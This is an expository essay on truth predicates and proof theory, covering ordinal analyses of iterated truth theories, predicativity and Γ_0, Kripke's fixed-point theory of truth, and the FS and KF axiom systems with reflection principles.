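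For PA this ordinal is ε_0, as Gerhard Gentzen showed. PA approaches it from below by means of an auxiliary formula. Given A, let J(b) be the formula

for every a, if A holds of everything below a, then A holds of everything below a + ω^b.

If A is progressive, so is J. J(0) holds because ω^0 = 1, and a progressive formula that holds of everything below a also holds of a. If J(b) holds, we can apply it repeatedly to get from a to a + ω^b, then to a + ω^b·2, and so on, which gives J(b + 1). The limit case follows from the cases below it. So transfinite induction up to β for J yields transfinite induction up to ω^β for A.

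PA has ordinary induction for every formula, which amounts to transfinite induction up to ω. Applying this to J gives induction up to ω^ω for A, and repeating the argument gives ω^(ω^ω) and so on. These ordinals approach ε_0, but each step uses a more complicated formula, so no single proof in PA covers all the steps.

With T_0, CT can state that transfinite induction up to the nth ordinal in the sequence holds for every arithmetical formula. It proves this for all n by induction on n, which gives transfinite induction for these formulas up to ε_0. T_0 thus combines infinitely many separate theorems into one, as T_ω did for the finite levels.

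CT proves transfinite induction for arithmetical formulas well past ε_0. Here ε_0, ε_1, ε_2 and so on are the ordinals κ for which ω^κ = κ. The argument that extends induction from ω to ε_0 also extends it from each ε_b to the next. Let I(b) be the formula expressing that every arithmetical formula satisfies transfinite induction up to ε_b. This formula contains T_0 and is progressive. The method with J also works for formulas containing T_0, so CT proves transfinite induction for I up to each ordinal below ε_0. Arithmetical formulas therefore satisfy transfinite induction up to ε_b for every b below ε_0, and the limit of these ε_b is ε_(ε_0).

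Beklemishev and Pakhomov confirm that this value is exact. They also cover the theories between CT_0 and CT. CT_0 has ordinal ε_ω, adding induction for Σ_1 formulas containing T_0 gives ε_(ω^ω), and each further quantifier adds another ω to the tower of exponents.

A second truth predicate repeats the process. RT_2 has transfinite induction below ε_0 for formulas with T_1, below ε_(ε_0) for formulas with T_0 but not T_1, and below the next ordinal in this sequence for arithmetical formulas. To describe the limit of the sequence ε_0, ε_(ε_0), … we need a family of functions that Oswald Veblen introduced in 1908:

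- φ_0(β) is ω^β.
- φ_1 lists in order the ordinals κ with φ_0(κ) = κ, so φ_1(β) is ε_β.
- φ_2 lists the ordinals κ with φ_1(κ) = κ. The first of them, φ_2(0), is the limit of ε_0, ε_(ε_0) and so on.
- In general, for α above 0, φ_α lists the ordinals that every earlier function in the family leaves unchanged.

So the proof-theoretic ordinal of RT_ω is φ_2(0). Carlucci and Zdanowski (2018) prove the sharper result, in *The strength of Ramsey Theorem for coloring relatively large sets*, that the arithmetical theorems of RT_ω are exactly those of PA plus transfinite induction up to each ordinal below φ_2(0).

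### Truth predicates and sets of numbers

Logicians had already measured many theories of sets of numbers in this way, and the levels of the truth hierarchy match some of the best-known ones. These theories add variables for sets to PA. Under the axiom scheme of arithmetical comprehension, every formula A(x) without quantifiers over sets defines the set of numbers x for which A(x) holds. The formula may contain free set variables. Comprehension with induction for sets gives the theory ACA_0. Allowing induction for every formula, including those that quantify over sets, gives the stronger theory ACA.

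A theory with one truth predicate, T_0, can interpret ACA by treating the code of each arithmetical formula with one free variable as a set, whose members are the numbers the formula is true of under T_0. Conversely, ACA can define arithmetical truth, so the two theories prove the same arithmetical sentences.

The match extends to more levels when we compare sets by computational difficulty. The Turing jump of a set X is the set of programs that halt when they can look up membership in X. ACA_0 proves that every set has a jump, and hence a second jump, a third, and so on. The ω-th jump of X combines all the finite ones. The ω-th jump of the empty set has the same computational difficulty as arithmetical truth, so each truth predicate corresponds to ω jumps. A proof in RT_ω uses finitely many truth predicates, and Carlucci and Zdanowski define them from the jumps numbered ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so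 on. The matching theory is ACA_0⁺, which proves that every set has an ω-th jump.

| Truth predicates | Theory | Proof-theoretic ordinal | Theory of sets with the same arithmetical theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | PA | ε_0 | ACA_0 |
| 1 | RT_1 (CT) | ε_(ε_0) | ACA |
| ω | RT_ω | φ_2(0) | ACA_0⁺ |
| ω + 1 | RT_(ω+1) | φ_2(ε_0) | ACA⁺, which is ACA_0⁺ with full induction |
| ω^ω | RT_(ω^ω) | φ_ω(0) | Jumps iterated any number of times below ω^ω |
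| ε_0 | RT_(ε_0) | φ_(ε_0)(0) | Jumps iterated any number of times below ε_0 |

The values from ω upwards follow from Beklemishev and Pakhomov's general theorem about iterated comprehension. In the last two rows, the number of truth predicates equals the bound on the number of jumps, even though each predicate corresponds to ω jumps, because multiplying these ordinals by ω on the left leaves them unchanged. For example, ω · ω^ω = ω^(1+ω) = ω^ω.

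Carlucci and Zdanowski also found a theorem of ordinary combinatorics that has exactly the strength of ω truth predicates. A finite set of numbers is "exactly large" if it has one more element than its smallest member, as {2, 5, 9} does. The theorem says that if we colour every exactly large set red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose exactly large subsets all have the same colour. A weak theory of computable sets, together with this theorem, proves the same arithmetical sentences as RT_ω.

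### Analysis by reflection

Traditional proofs of results like those in the table turn finite proofs into infinitely branching ones and then simplify them. Beklemishev and Pakhomov use reflection principles instead. Their base theory is the conservative one with only T-sentences for its truth predicates, so all the strength comes from the reflection principles they add.

One round of uniform reflection over the basic theory, for formulas containing T_0, gives a theory equivalent to CT. To find out what this theory proves about numbers alone, one can use two conservation theorems, which replace a reflection principle for complex formulas with many rounds of reflection for simpler ones.

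- To remove a quantifier, they replace reflection at one level of complexity by ω successive rounds at the level below. The exchange preserves all theorems of the lower complexity.
- To remove the truth predicate, they replace reflection for Π_1 formulas containing T_0 by uniform reflection for arithmetical formulas. The exchange preserves all arithmetical theorems.

Repeated exchanges produce longer and longer sequences of rounds, for a total of ε_0. The arithmetical theorems of CT are therefore those of PA with uniform reflection added ε_0 times. If we keep exchanging until only consistency statements remain, we need ε_(ε_0) of them to recover the Π_1 theorems of CT.

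This method also addresses the problem of artificial ordinal notations. Beklemishev and Pakhomov represent combinations of reflection principles by finite strings of symbols and place one string below another if the second string's principle proves the consistency of the first's. The strings then form a well-ordering and serve as the ordinal notations themselves. The Veblen functions are needed only for comparison with other results.

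### Climbing only as far as one can prove

Suppose a person accepts PA and is willing to add truth predicates. The natural argument that RT_α is sound uses transfinite induction, showing that level β is sound if every level below it is. This argument works only if α is well-ordered, which the person may not know. Georg Kreisel therefore proposed a condition called autonomy, under which one may move to level α only after proving, at a level one has already accepted, that α is well-ordered.

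Kreisel had in mind predicativism, a philosophy of mathematics that Henri Poincaré, Bertrand Russell and Hermann Weyl once advocated. Predicativists accept the natural numbers but hold that every other set needs a definition that refers only to things already available. Ramified analysis applies Russell's idea of orders to sets of numbers by letting the definition of a set at level α quantify only over sets at lower levels. According to *Supervaluations, truth, and intuitionistic logic* (2025), ramified analysis and the system of iterated truth predicates can each be reduced to the other for levels below the ordinal Γ_0.

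*Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (2018) defines the autonomy condition for ramified analysis in stages. The ordinal 0 is predicative. If α is predicative and ramified analysis up to level α proves that some computable ordering is a well-ordering, then the length of that ordering is also predicative. Because set variables come in levels, no single formula can express that an ordering is well-ordered with respect to all sets. The proof establishes well-ordering with respect to sets of the lowest level, and a rule for limit levels then extends the result to each new level.

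The table shows how far this takes us if we apply the same condition to truth predicates:

1. PA proves transfinite induction up to each ordinal below ε_0. So we may accept RT_α for every α below ε_0.
2. Together these levels prove transfinite induction up to each ordinal below φ_(ε_0)(0). So we may accept every level below that ordinal.
3. Those levels in turn take us to φ_κ(0), where κ is the ordinal φ_(ε_0)(0) from step 2.

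Each round replaces an ordinal κ by φ_κ(0). The limit of these rounds is Γ_0, the first ordinal with φ_κ(0) = κ. No finite number of rounds reaches it, because if α is below Γ_0, then so is φ_α(0). Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently proved in the 1960s that Γ_0 is the exact limit of the autonomous process for ramified analysis. Many logicians have since called Γ_0 the ordinal of predicativity.

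The agreement of different approaches is part of the evidence for that name. Weaver, who rejects the identification, lists nine formal systems that logicians proposed as models of predicative reasoning, and all of them have the same provable ordinals. Some of the later ones do not mention well-orderings or levels. A type-free truth theory in *Nonclassical truth with classical strength* (2020) also has the ordinal Γ_0 and defines the truth predicates of every level below it. Harvey Friedman's theory ATR_0, which is equivalent to many theorems of ordinary mathematics over a weak base theory, has the same ordinal.

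### From induction to recursion

In *Predicativity Beyond Γ0* (2005), Weaver argues that no coherent philosophical position accepts every ordinal below Γ_0 but not Γ_0 itself. He questions whether autonomous progressions describe what a predicativist can know, not whether the theorems of Feferman and Schütte are correct. He thinks the progressions allow too much in one respect and too little in another.

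They allow too much because they pass from induction to recursion. Suppose that a predicativist has proved that a is well-ordered. The proof establishes that every progressive set contains all the ordinals below a. To then accept the theory S_a at stage a of the progression, the predicativist needs transfinite induction for the property "all theorems of S_b are true". But the predicativist has no set defined by that property, and the language of the theory cannot even express it. In classical mathematics the difference hardly matters, because for any formula A we can form the set of all b with A(b) and apply induction to it. A predicativist rejects that general principle of set formation.

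S_a proves that we can iterate the Turing jump up to a by recursion, building each jump from the earlier ones. This is formally stronger than transfinite induction up to a for sets. So according to Weaver, the autonomy condition requires a proof of induction but then licenses recursion.

The truth hierarchy contains a similar mismatch between languages. When PA proves transfinite induction up to some β, it does so only for arithmetical formulas, but "RT_b is sound for every b below β" needs truth predicates that PA does not have. Anyone who uses the proof to justify moving from PA to RT_β must therefore assume that induction up to β also holds for formulas containing those predicates.

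Suppose we let the predicativist make this step anyway. Then the standard analysis allows too little. A person who can always infer the soundness of S_a from a proof that a is well-ordered should also accept the general statement

for all a, if a is well-ordered, then every theorem of S_a is true.

This principle lets one prove that Γ_0 is well-ordered. A predicativist who stops exactly at Γ_0 must be able to make the inference in every case but unable to recognise that it is valid in general. Weaver finds this absurd because the proof that leads from one ordinal in the sequence to the next is essentially the same each time, so anyone who understands induction on the natural numbers should be able to see that the process never fails.

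### Replies on behalf of Γ_0

Kreisel's first answer, which Weaver quotes, is that the general principle involves the concept of predicative proof, which has no place within predicative mathematics. Weaver replies that each application of the principle involves the same concept. By Kreisel's standard, a predicativist could not accept modus ponens as a general rule either.

A later passage by Kreisel suggests a better answer, which Weaver reconstructs. The proof that takes us from one ordinal in the sequence to the next uses sets from the level we have just reached. At any time only finitely many of these proofs are available, because the later ones refer to sets that do not exist yet. So a predicativist can accept each proof as it becomes available without ever being able to survey the whole sequence. Weaver objects that this reasoning would stop the predicativist much earlier, because accepting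 level ω of the ramified hierarchy already requires seeing that levels 0, 1, 2 and so on all exist, without constructing them one at a time.

Feferman made a similar point about a later system that avoids ordinals. In that system, new function symbols are introduced one by one, each after a proof that it is well defined, and there is no stage at which all of them are meaningful. To judge the system as a whole, one would have to understand all the symbols together. Weaver answers that understanding the procedure for introducing them is enough.

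The standard view is more plausible than Weaver allows in at least one respect. It is not odd for a theory to prove every instance of a claim but not the generalisation. RT_ω does this with the consistency of the finite levels, and PA can verify that it does. Weaver grants that a reasoner's outlook might rule out the step to the general claim. A finitist, for example, may be unable to treat an infinite collection of statements as a legitimate object. But predicativists accept the natural numbers as a completed whole and use induction on them freely. A defender of Γ_0 therefore has to explain what other limitation stops predicativists from taking the step, and the answers Weaver surveys are unconvincing.

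### Weaver's acceptance predicate

Weaver's own proposal replaces the informal act of accepting a level with a predicate. The 2022 paper starts from any theory S that extends PA and builds a larger theory, here called W(S). Its language has a truth predicate T_a for every a in a fixed notation system, along with a predicate Acc. The formula Acc(a) means that we accept the hierarchy up to and including T_a. Besides the axioms of S, the theory has:

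- **Progress.** Acc(a) holds if and only if Acc(b) holds for every b below a.
- **Conditional truth axioms.** For each a and each axiom B of the truth theory for T_a, the sentence "if Acc(a), then B".
- **Induction.** Ordinary induction on the natural numbers for formulas of S that may also contain Acc.

W(S) does not assume that the notations are well-ordered. The axiom of progress gives Acc(0), since nothing lies below 0. To prove Acc(a) for a large a, we need transfinite induction up to a for the formula Acc, and we cannot use the axioms for T_a until we have that proof. W(S) thus builds the autonomy condition into a single theory. It also requires induction only for Acc, the predicate that expresses acceptance, so we do not need to pass from sets to arbitrary properties.

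Weaver appeals to infinitely long sentences to justify the move from S to a truth theory for S. Anyone who accepts countably infinite conjunctions can define T by the conjunction of all the T-sentences for the language of S, and can derive the truth axioms from that definition. The same reasoning supports the axiom of progress, because someone who has accepted all the levels below a can accept a truth predicate for the combined language of those levels.

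The main theorem concerns the sequence γ_0 = 0, γ_1 = 1, γ_2 = ε_0, γ_3 = φ_(ε_0)(0) and so on, in which each term after the first is φ_κ(0) for the previous term κ. Its limit is Γ_0. Let C(a) say, roughly, that the following property of b is progressive: every progressive formula holds of φ_a(b). Weaver proves that if Acc(c) holds for a suitable c, then C is itself progressive up to c. For n of at least 2, we can then move along the sequence as follows:

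1. Assume transfinite induction up to γ_n for all formulas of W(S). Applied to Acc, it gives Acc(γ_n).
2. The axioms for the truth predicates up to γ_n are now available, so C is progressive up to γ_n.
3. By the same assumption, C(a) holds for every a below γ_n.
4. So every progressive formula of S holds of φ_a(0) for every a below γ_n. These ordinals approach γ_(n+1), which gives transfinite induction up to γ_(n+1) for formulas of S.

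The assumption is about formulas of W(S), but the conclusion covers only formulas of the smaller theory S, so we cannot use the result as the assumption for the next step. Weaver gets around this by applying the construction repeatedly, to get W(PA), W(W(PA)) and so on. The nth theory proves transfinite induction up to ε_0 for formulas of the theory before it. From there we move back through the theories, gaining one term of the sequence each time we pass to a smaller one. To reach larger ordinals, we apply the construction more times at the start.

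The union of these finite stacks proves transfinite induction up to each ordinal below Γ_0, for every formula of its language. One more application of W goes past Γ_0, just as T_ω went past the finite levels. The new theory has a truth predicate for the whole union, so it can combine the results for γ_0, γ_1, γ_2 and so on into a single statement.

Weaver argued in 2005 that this approach reaches the small Veblen ordinal, which is much larger than Γ_0. Asger Ipsen later found an error in that paper's proof of an important lemma. Weaver maintains that the lemma is correct. The 2022 paper, which calls the Feferman–Schütte analysis "utter nonsense", gives a simpler proof of the more modest result about Γ_0.

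The mathematics of W(S) does not settle the philosophical question. The axiom of progress is a general statement about when to accept a level, and Kreisel denied that predicativists can make such statements, so anyone who agrees with him will reject Acc from the start. But they must then explain why a predicativist may climb even from PA to the levels below ε_0, since each step relies on an instance of the same principle. Beklemishev and Pakhomov are sympathetic to Weaver's doubts but still study the theories below Γ_0 as a natural class, whether or not these theories capture what predicativists can prove.

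## Can one untyped truth predicate replace the hierarchy?

The typed hierarchy has a separate truth predicate for every level, but English has a single word, "true". Kripke argued in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) that typing also fails to make sense of some ordinary conversations. His example comes from the Watergate scandal, in which John Dean, a former White House counsel, testified against President Richard Nixon. Suppose Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each means to include the other's assertion. In a typed hierarchy, a statement can ascribe truth or falsity only to statements at lower levels, so each assertion would have to be at a higher level than the other, which is impossible.

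Yet we can often work out who is right. If Dean has made even one true statement about Watergate, Nixon's sweeping claim is false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, Dean's claim is true.

A defender of the hierarchy can reply that "true" is ambiguous and that the context of an utterance and the speaker's intentions determine its subscript. Kripke finds an argument like this in a 1974 paper by Charles Parsons. But a speaker who calls all of Nixon's statements false usually doesn't know their levels, and a subscript that is too low would exclude some of them. If Nixon and Dean each call all of the other's statements false, no pair of subscripts works, however well informed they are. Kripke concludes that a statement's level should depend on what the people in question actually said.

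One drawback of an untyped truth predicate is that we can't pick out the paradoxical sentences by their form, which is how the typed hierarchy excludes them. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false. Normally this sentence is unproblematic. But suppose also that this is Jones's only statement about Watergate, that Nixon has said that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and that Nixon's other statements about Watergate are evenly split between true and false. Then Jones's statement is true if and only if it is false.

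### Kripke's fixed points

Kripke's own theory uses one predicate T, which may apply to sentences that contain T. Let L_T be the language of arithmetic with this predicate added. T can be undefined for some sentences, and compound sentences follow Stephen Kleene's strong rules for truth-value gaps. "Not φ" is true if φ is false, and false if φ is true. A disjunction is true if at least one disjunct is true, even if the other has no truth value, and false if both are false. "For all x, φ(x)" is true if every instance is true, and false if some instance is false. Otherwise these compounds have no truth value.

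The construction proceeds in stages:

1. At stage 0, T is undefined for every sentence. Arithmetical sentences have their usual truth values.
2. At each successor stage, T holds of the sentences that were true at the stage before and fails for those that were false.
3. At a limit stage, T combines all the verdicts from earlier stages.

Under Kleene's rules, filling a gap never changes a truth value that a sentence already has, so later stages can only add truth values. The sentences of L_T form a set, so the process eventually reaches a stage with none left to add. This stage is a fixed point, where T is true of exactly the true sentences of L_T and false of exactly the false ones. For the language of arithmetic, the process stops at the first non-computable ordinal. Tarski's theorem does not rule out such a fixed point, because the theorem applies to languages in which every sentence is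 either true or false.

Suppose Dean claims that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon claims the same about Dean. Suppose also that Dean has made one true statement about Watergate that doesn't mention truth, and that Nixon's other statements about it are all false and don't mention truth either. At stage 1, T is true of Dean's true statement, which makes Nixon's claim false. At stage 2, T is false of everything Nixon has said about Watergate, including that claim, so Dean's claim is true. If neither man has said anything else about Watergate, both claims remain without a truth value.

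The liar λ, which is equivalent to "not T(⌜λ⌝)", never gets a truth value. It could get one only at a stage where T is already defined for λ, and T is defined for λ only if λ had a truth value at an earlier stage, so there is no first stage at which λ gets one. The same argument applies to the truth-teller, a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is true. But if we start the construction with T holding of the truth-teller, we reach a different fixed point in which it is true. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value in the smallest fixed point and paradoxical if it has none in any fixed point. The liar is paradoxical, and the truth-teller is neither.

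### The liar after the fixed point

In the smallest fixed point λ is not true, since T never comes to hold of it. But we can't say so in L_T, because "not T(⌜λ⌝)" is equivalent to λ and has no truth value either. We need a metalanguage to say it, and Kripke admits that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

We could instead "close off" the fixed point by making T false of every sentence outside its extension. The language is then classical, and "not T(⌜λ⌝)" is true. The equivalent sentence λ is therefore also true, although T is false of it. So T is no longer the truth predicate of the closed-off language, and we must define a new one outside that language.

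People who think about the liar often conclude that the sentence is not true, notice that this is what it claims, and then call it true after all. Contextual theories accept this reasoning and hold that the context changes partway through. According to Leonard, in *Burge's Contextual Theory of Truth and the Super-Liar Paradox*, Tyler Burge proposed in 1979 that "true" works like an indexical, so that its extension varies with context. Parsons places the change in the quantifiers. When someone says that there is nothing left in the fridge, the context limits which things count, and it can similarly limit which propositions are available. Murzi and Rossi (2018) set out this view in detail in *Reflection Principles and the Liar in Context*. On this view, the liar amounts to "this sentence expresses no true proposition". It expresses none in the first context but a true one in a later, wider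 context.

Glanzberg (2012), in *Complexity and Hierarchy in Truth Predicates*, agrees that the Nixon and Dean example is decisive against Tarski's hierarchy, but defends a hierarchy with much broader levels. Each level is an entire Kripke fixed point. To move up a level, we close off the fixed point, treat its truth predicate as part of what we are describing, and repeat Kripke's construction. The new truth predicate then holds of the statement that the old one does not hold of the liar. Nixon's and Dean's claims can all be made at a single level, as in Kripke's theory. They would have to change levels only if they began arguing about a liar sentence.

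This answers the original objection but leaves others. Christopher Gauker complains that contextualists have no good reason, apart from avoiding the paradox, to say that the context changes. Glanzberg had earlier explained the change by saying that the relation between sentences and the propositions they express becomes salient during the argument. Murzi and Rossi reply that the steps where the shift is supposed to occur follow from one another by pure logic. They instead compare the shift to arithmetical reflection, treating the move from a proof of λ to the claim that λ is true as a kind of reflection on the reasoning in the current context. By Löb's theorem, a theory cannot in general do this for itself, so anyone who makes the move must have reached a stronger context.

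Another problem is the "super-liar", a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true in any context". If it is not true in any context, then its claim is correct, and it should be true in a wider one. If it is true in some context, then its claim is wrong. Burge replies, in a passage Leonard quotes, that the theory concerns "true" and not "true at a level", so we cannot quantify over the subscripts. Leonard points out that we can say in ordinary English that a sentence is not true "no matter how you look at it".

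Glanzberg also considers the objection that there is only one concept of truth, and replies by comparing truth with mathematical proof. PA, PA with uniform reflection, and the further theories in that series are all attempts to describe what counts as a proof in arithmetic, yet nobody concludes that there are many concepts of proof. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because all those provability predicates are definable in arithmetic, while a new truth predicate requires more resources. He also accepts that no level provides a complete theory of truth. A speaker in such a hierarchy therefore cannot say that everything they accept, at every level, is true.

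### Two sets of axioms

Kripke defines truth in set theory, so we need axioms for T to compare his approach with the theories RT_α. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two results by Vann McGee that rule out choosing these axioms by keeping as many T-sentences as consistency allows. There are uncountably many maximal consistent sets of T-sentences, and a single T-sentence can settle an unrelated question in arithmetic. The second result follows from the diagonal lemma, which gives, for any arithmetical sentence σ, a sentence δ equivalent to "T(⌜δ⌝) if and only if σ". The T-sentence for δ is then equivalent to σ. So a consistent set of T-sentences can imply false arithmetical sentences, such as "PA is inconsistent".

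Logicians have therefore tried to remove the types from the compositional axioms instead. The most studied theories of this kind are FS, named after Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard, and KF, named after Kripke and Solomon Feferman. Both use classical logic and contain PA with induction for all formulas of L_T. They also share the axioms for equations, conjunction and "for all", which are no longer restricted to arithmetical sentences. The table shows where they differ, where φ is any sentence of L_T.

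| Subject | FS | KF |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | T(⌜not φ⌝) ↔ not T(⌜φ⌝) | A separate clause for the negation of each kind of sentence. For example, "not (φ ∧ ψ)" is true if and only if "not φ" is true or "not ψ" is true |
| Truth of truth ascriptions | Two rules: from a theorem φ infer T(⌜φ⌝), and from a theorem T(⌜φ⌝) infer φ | T(⌜T(⌜φ⌝)⌝) ↔ T(⌜φ⌝), and T(⌜not T(⌜φ⌝)⌝) ↔ T(⌜not φ⌝) |

We cannot combine FS's negation axiom with KF's first axiom for truth ascriptions. Take a liar sentence of the exact form "not T(l)", where l is a term that names this very sentence. (Such a term exists if the language has enough function symbols.)

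1. By the negation axiom, T(⌜not T(l)⌝) ↔ not T(⌜T(l)⌝).
2. By the axiom for truth ascriptions, T(⌜T(l)⌝) ↔ T(l).
3. So T(⌜not T(l)⌝) ↔ not T(l).
4. Since l names the sentence "not T(l)", the left side of step 3 is equivalent to T(l), which is a contradiction.

The typed hierarchy has counterparts of both the negation axiom and the general axiom for truth ascriptions. They are compatible there because the axiom for truth ascriptions connects two different predicates, T_α and T_β. Without the subscripts, the two axioms contradict each other. FS therefore gives up the general axiom for truth ascriptions. KF gives up the negation axiom, so a sentence and its negation can both be untrue or both be true. Kripke's fixed points don't allow both to be true, so some versions of KF add the axiom that no sentence is true together with its negation.

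### The hierarchy inside FS and KF

FS and KF have no types, but we can define typed truth predicates in both, as Kripke did for his fixed points. Let T_0(x) mean "x codes an arithmetical sentence and T(x)", let T_1(x) mean "x codes a sentence built from arithmetical formulas and T_0, and T(x)", and so on. Each T_β is the single predicate T restricted to the sentences of one level.

The defined predicates must satisfy the axioms of the hierarchy, including the negation axiom that KF lacks. In KF the argument is as follows:

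1. For any equation, exactly one of the equation and its negation is true. KF's clauses for compound sentences extend this to all arithmetical sentences, by induction on their complexity. So T_0 satisfies the negation axiom.
2. At the next level, the simplest new sentences have the form T_0(t), which now means "t codes an arithmetical sentence and T(t)". If t names an arithmetical sentence φ, KF's axioms for truth ascriptions reduce the truth of this sentence to that of φ, and the truth of its negation to that of "not φ". By step 1, exactly one of these is true.
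3. If t names anything else, the first half of the conjunction is false. The conjunction is then not true, and its negation is.
4. The clauses for compounds extend this to every sentence of the level, so T_1 satisfies the negation axiom too.

Repeating the argument in KF up to an ordinal α requires transfinite induction up to α for formulas that contain T. KF has ordinary induction for such formulas, so Gentzen's method yields transfinite induction up to each ordinal below ε_0, as it does in PA for arithmetical formulas. KF therefore contains a typed truth predicate for every level below ε_0. Feferman showed that KF proves exactly the same arithmetical sentences as RT_(ε_0).

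FS can define truth predicates only for the finite levels of the hierarchy. The general axiom for truth ascriptions is inconsistent with FS, but FS can prove it for arithmetical sentences by applying the rule "from φ infer T(⌜φ⌝)" to the truth axioms. This is enough to define T_1. Each further level requires another application of the rule, and a proof can contain only finitely many applications. In 1994 Halbach proved that FS has the same arithmetical theorems as RT_ω.

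Other untyped theories are stronger. Kripke also considers an alternative to Kleene's rules that counts a sentence as true if it comes out true however we fill the gaps in T. Andrea Cantini's theory VF, which follows this idea, is stronger than all the levels below Γ_0 together. But in VF a disjunction such as "λ or not λ" can be true although neither disjunct is.

One untyped truth predicate can thus replace infinitely many typed ones for mathematical purposes. But we can use it to endorse its own theory's theorems only if the theory also proves that those theorems are true.

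### Can FS or KF endorse itself?

An advantage of FS is that it proves T(⌜φ⌝) whenever it proves φ. But McGee found in 1985 that theories like FS are ω-inconsistent. For some formula φ(x), they prove φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and also prove that φ(x) fails for some x.

Given a sentence γ, let f(0) be the code of γ, f(1) the code of "T(⌜γ⌝)", f(2) the code of "T(⌜T(⌜γ⌝)⌝)", and so on. By the diagonal lemma, we can choose γ to be equivalent to "for some n, not T(f(n))".

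1. Suppose γ fails. Then T(f(n)) for every n. When n is 0, this gives T(⌜γ⌝).
2. It also follows that T(f(n + 1)) for every n. Since f(n + 1) codes "T(f(n))", the axiom for "for all" shows that T holds of "for all n, T(f(n))". That sentence is provably equivalent to "not γ", so T(⌜not γ⌝).
3. By the negation axiom, T cannot hold of both γ and "not γ". So FS proves γ.
4. By the rule for introducing T, FS proves T(⌜γ⌝), then T(⌜T(⌜γ⌝)⌝), and so on. It thus proves T(f(n)) for each particular n, although γ implies that T(f(n)) fails for some n.

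So no interpretation of FS can have only the ordinary natural numbers. But the arithmetical theorems of FS are all true, which we can show by interpreting each proof separately. We start with any set of sentences as the extension of T, and repeatedly replace it with the set of sentences that are true under the current interpretation. After enough replacements, the interpretation satisfies every line of a given proof in FS. The natural numbers stay the same, so any arithmetical conclusion is true. Longer proofs may need more replacements, and no single extension of T works for every proof.

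For each theorem of FS, FS also proves that the theorem is true, but adding the statement that all its theorems are true (global reflection) makes FS inconsistent. PA can verify that FS proves T(f(n)) for every n, so global reflection and the truth of γ together yield "for all n, T(f(n))", which contradicts γ. The theory that combined the finite stages in Halbach's earlier example against implicit commitment had the same defect.

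KF avoids this problem because it has many interpretations over the ordinary numbers, including Kripke's fixed points after closing off. However, if we add an axiom saying that no sentence is true together with its negation, KF strangely proves both the liar sentence λ and that λ is not true. Since λ is "not T(⌜λ⌝)", KF's second axiom for truth ascriptions gives T(⌜λ⌝) ↔ T(⌜not λ⌝). The added axiom rules out both being true, so neither is. This proves "not T(⌜λ⌝)", and hence λ. We cannot add the rule "from φ infer T(⌜φ⌝)", because it would yield T(⌜λ⌝).

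Fischer, Nicolai and Horsten (2017), in *Iterated Reflection over Full Disquotational Truth*, describe what happens when we add global reflection to theories like KF.

1. By classical logic and the diagonal lemma, the theory proves "either λ and not T(⌜λ⌝), or not λ and T(⌜λ⌝)".
2. By global reflection, this disjunction is true. By the truth axioms, one of its two halves is true.
3. If the first half is true, so are λ and "not T(⌜λ⌝)", and the truth of the latter gives T(⌜not λ⌝).
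4. If the second half is true, so are "not λ" and "T(⌜λ⌝)", and the truth of the latter gives T(⌜λ⌝).
5. In both cases, λ and "not λ" are both true.

Global reflection therefore excludes every consistent fixed point, meaning one in which no sentence is true together with its negation. If the theory has an axiom ruling out sentences that are true together with their negations, adding global reflection makes it inconsistent. Uniform reflection does not have this effect, because its conclusion is φ rather than T(⌜φ⌝). Every consistent fixed point still satisfies KF with uniform reflection added.

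This separates two principles that we treated earlier as versions of the same idea. KF uses classical logic, but its truth predicate follows a logic with truth-value gaps. For example, "λ or not λ" is a theorem of KF, yet it has no truth value in Kripke's smallest fixed point. So "Everything KF proves is true" is wrong if "true" means what Kripke intended. This problem differs from the obstacle that Löb's theorem raises for sound theories, because it arises even when we reflect on KF from a stronger theory.

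### Reflection in a weaker logic

One response is to replace truth with another notion, such as Weaver's assertibility or a probabilistic form of truth. Fischer and colleagues instead keep truth and change the logic to Basic De Morgan logic (Hartry Field's name for it), which allows sentences to be neither true nor false, or both. Their starting theory adds to a weak arithmetic rules that let us infer T(⌜φ⌝) from φ, and φ from T(⌜φ⌝), for every sentence φ of L_T. These rules apply even when the premise is only an assumption.

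In classical logic these inferences would be enough to produce the liar paradox, where we conclude "not λ" because λ leads to its own negation. This step is invalid in the weaker logic, since λ may be neither true nor false, or both.

With these principles for formulas φ(x) as well as sentences, global and uniform reflection coincide, if we state them as rules for a theory S:

- **Uniform rule.** If we have derived "S proves φ(x)", infer φ(x).
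- **Global rule.** If we have derived "x is a sentence and S proves x", infer T(x).

The global rule yields the uniform one much as it does in classical logic, since we can infer φ(x) from its truth. The uniform rule also yields the global one, which is new. Suppose we have derived that S proves the sentence x. Since S contains the truth principles, it also proves that x is true. Applying the uniform rule to the formula T(x) then gives T(x).

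We can also repeat the reflection. Fischer and colleagues use a stronger version of the uniform rule, which covers the inferences S permits as well as its theorems. Two rounds are enough to derive the axioms for "not", "and" and "for all", which the starting theory lacks. The resulting theory includes PKF ("partial KF"), which Halbach and Horsten designed as a counterpart to KF in a logic with gaps, and proves more transfinite induction than PKF does. Further rounds reach the strength of KF.

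Each application of the uniform reflection rule refers to provability in the previous theory and produces a new theory with more theorems. Like PA, none of these theories is closed under the rule for its own provability, because arithmetical sentences still obey classical logic. The theories still form a hierarchy, even though they all use the same truth predicate.

Reasoning also becomes harder because we cannot always turn an inference into a conditional. For example, we can infer λ from λ, but "if λ then λ" is not a theorem when "if φ then ψ" means "not φ or ψ". Reflection therefore has to be a rule, because we can no longer write "if S proves x, then x is true" and use it inside a longer argument as we would in classical logic. Partly for this reason, Field has proposed adding a stronger conditional. We also can't state within the theory that the liar is not true, a limitation Kripke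 already accepted for his fixed points.

Because of its weaker logic, PKF proves far less about numbers than KF does, even though the two theories differ in their logic only for sentences about truth. KF has transfinite induction for formulas containing T up to each ordinal below ε_0, but PKF has it only up to each ordinal below ω^ω. We can therefore define typed truth predicates in PKF only for levels below ω^ω.

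## What goes wrong for an agent that must trust its own reasoning?

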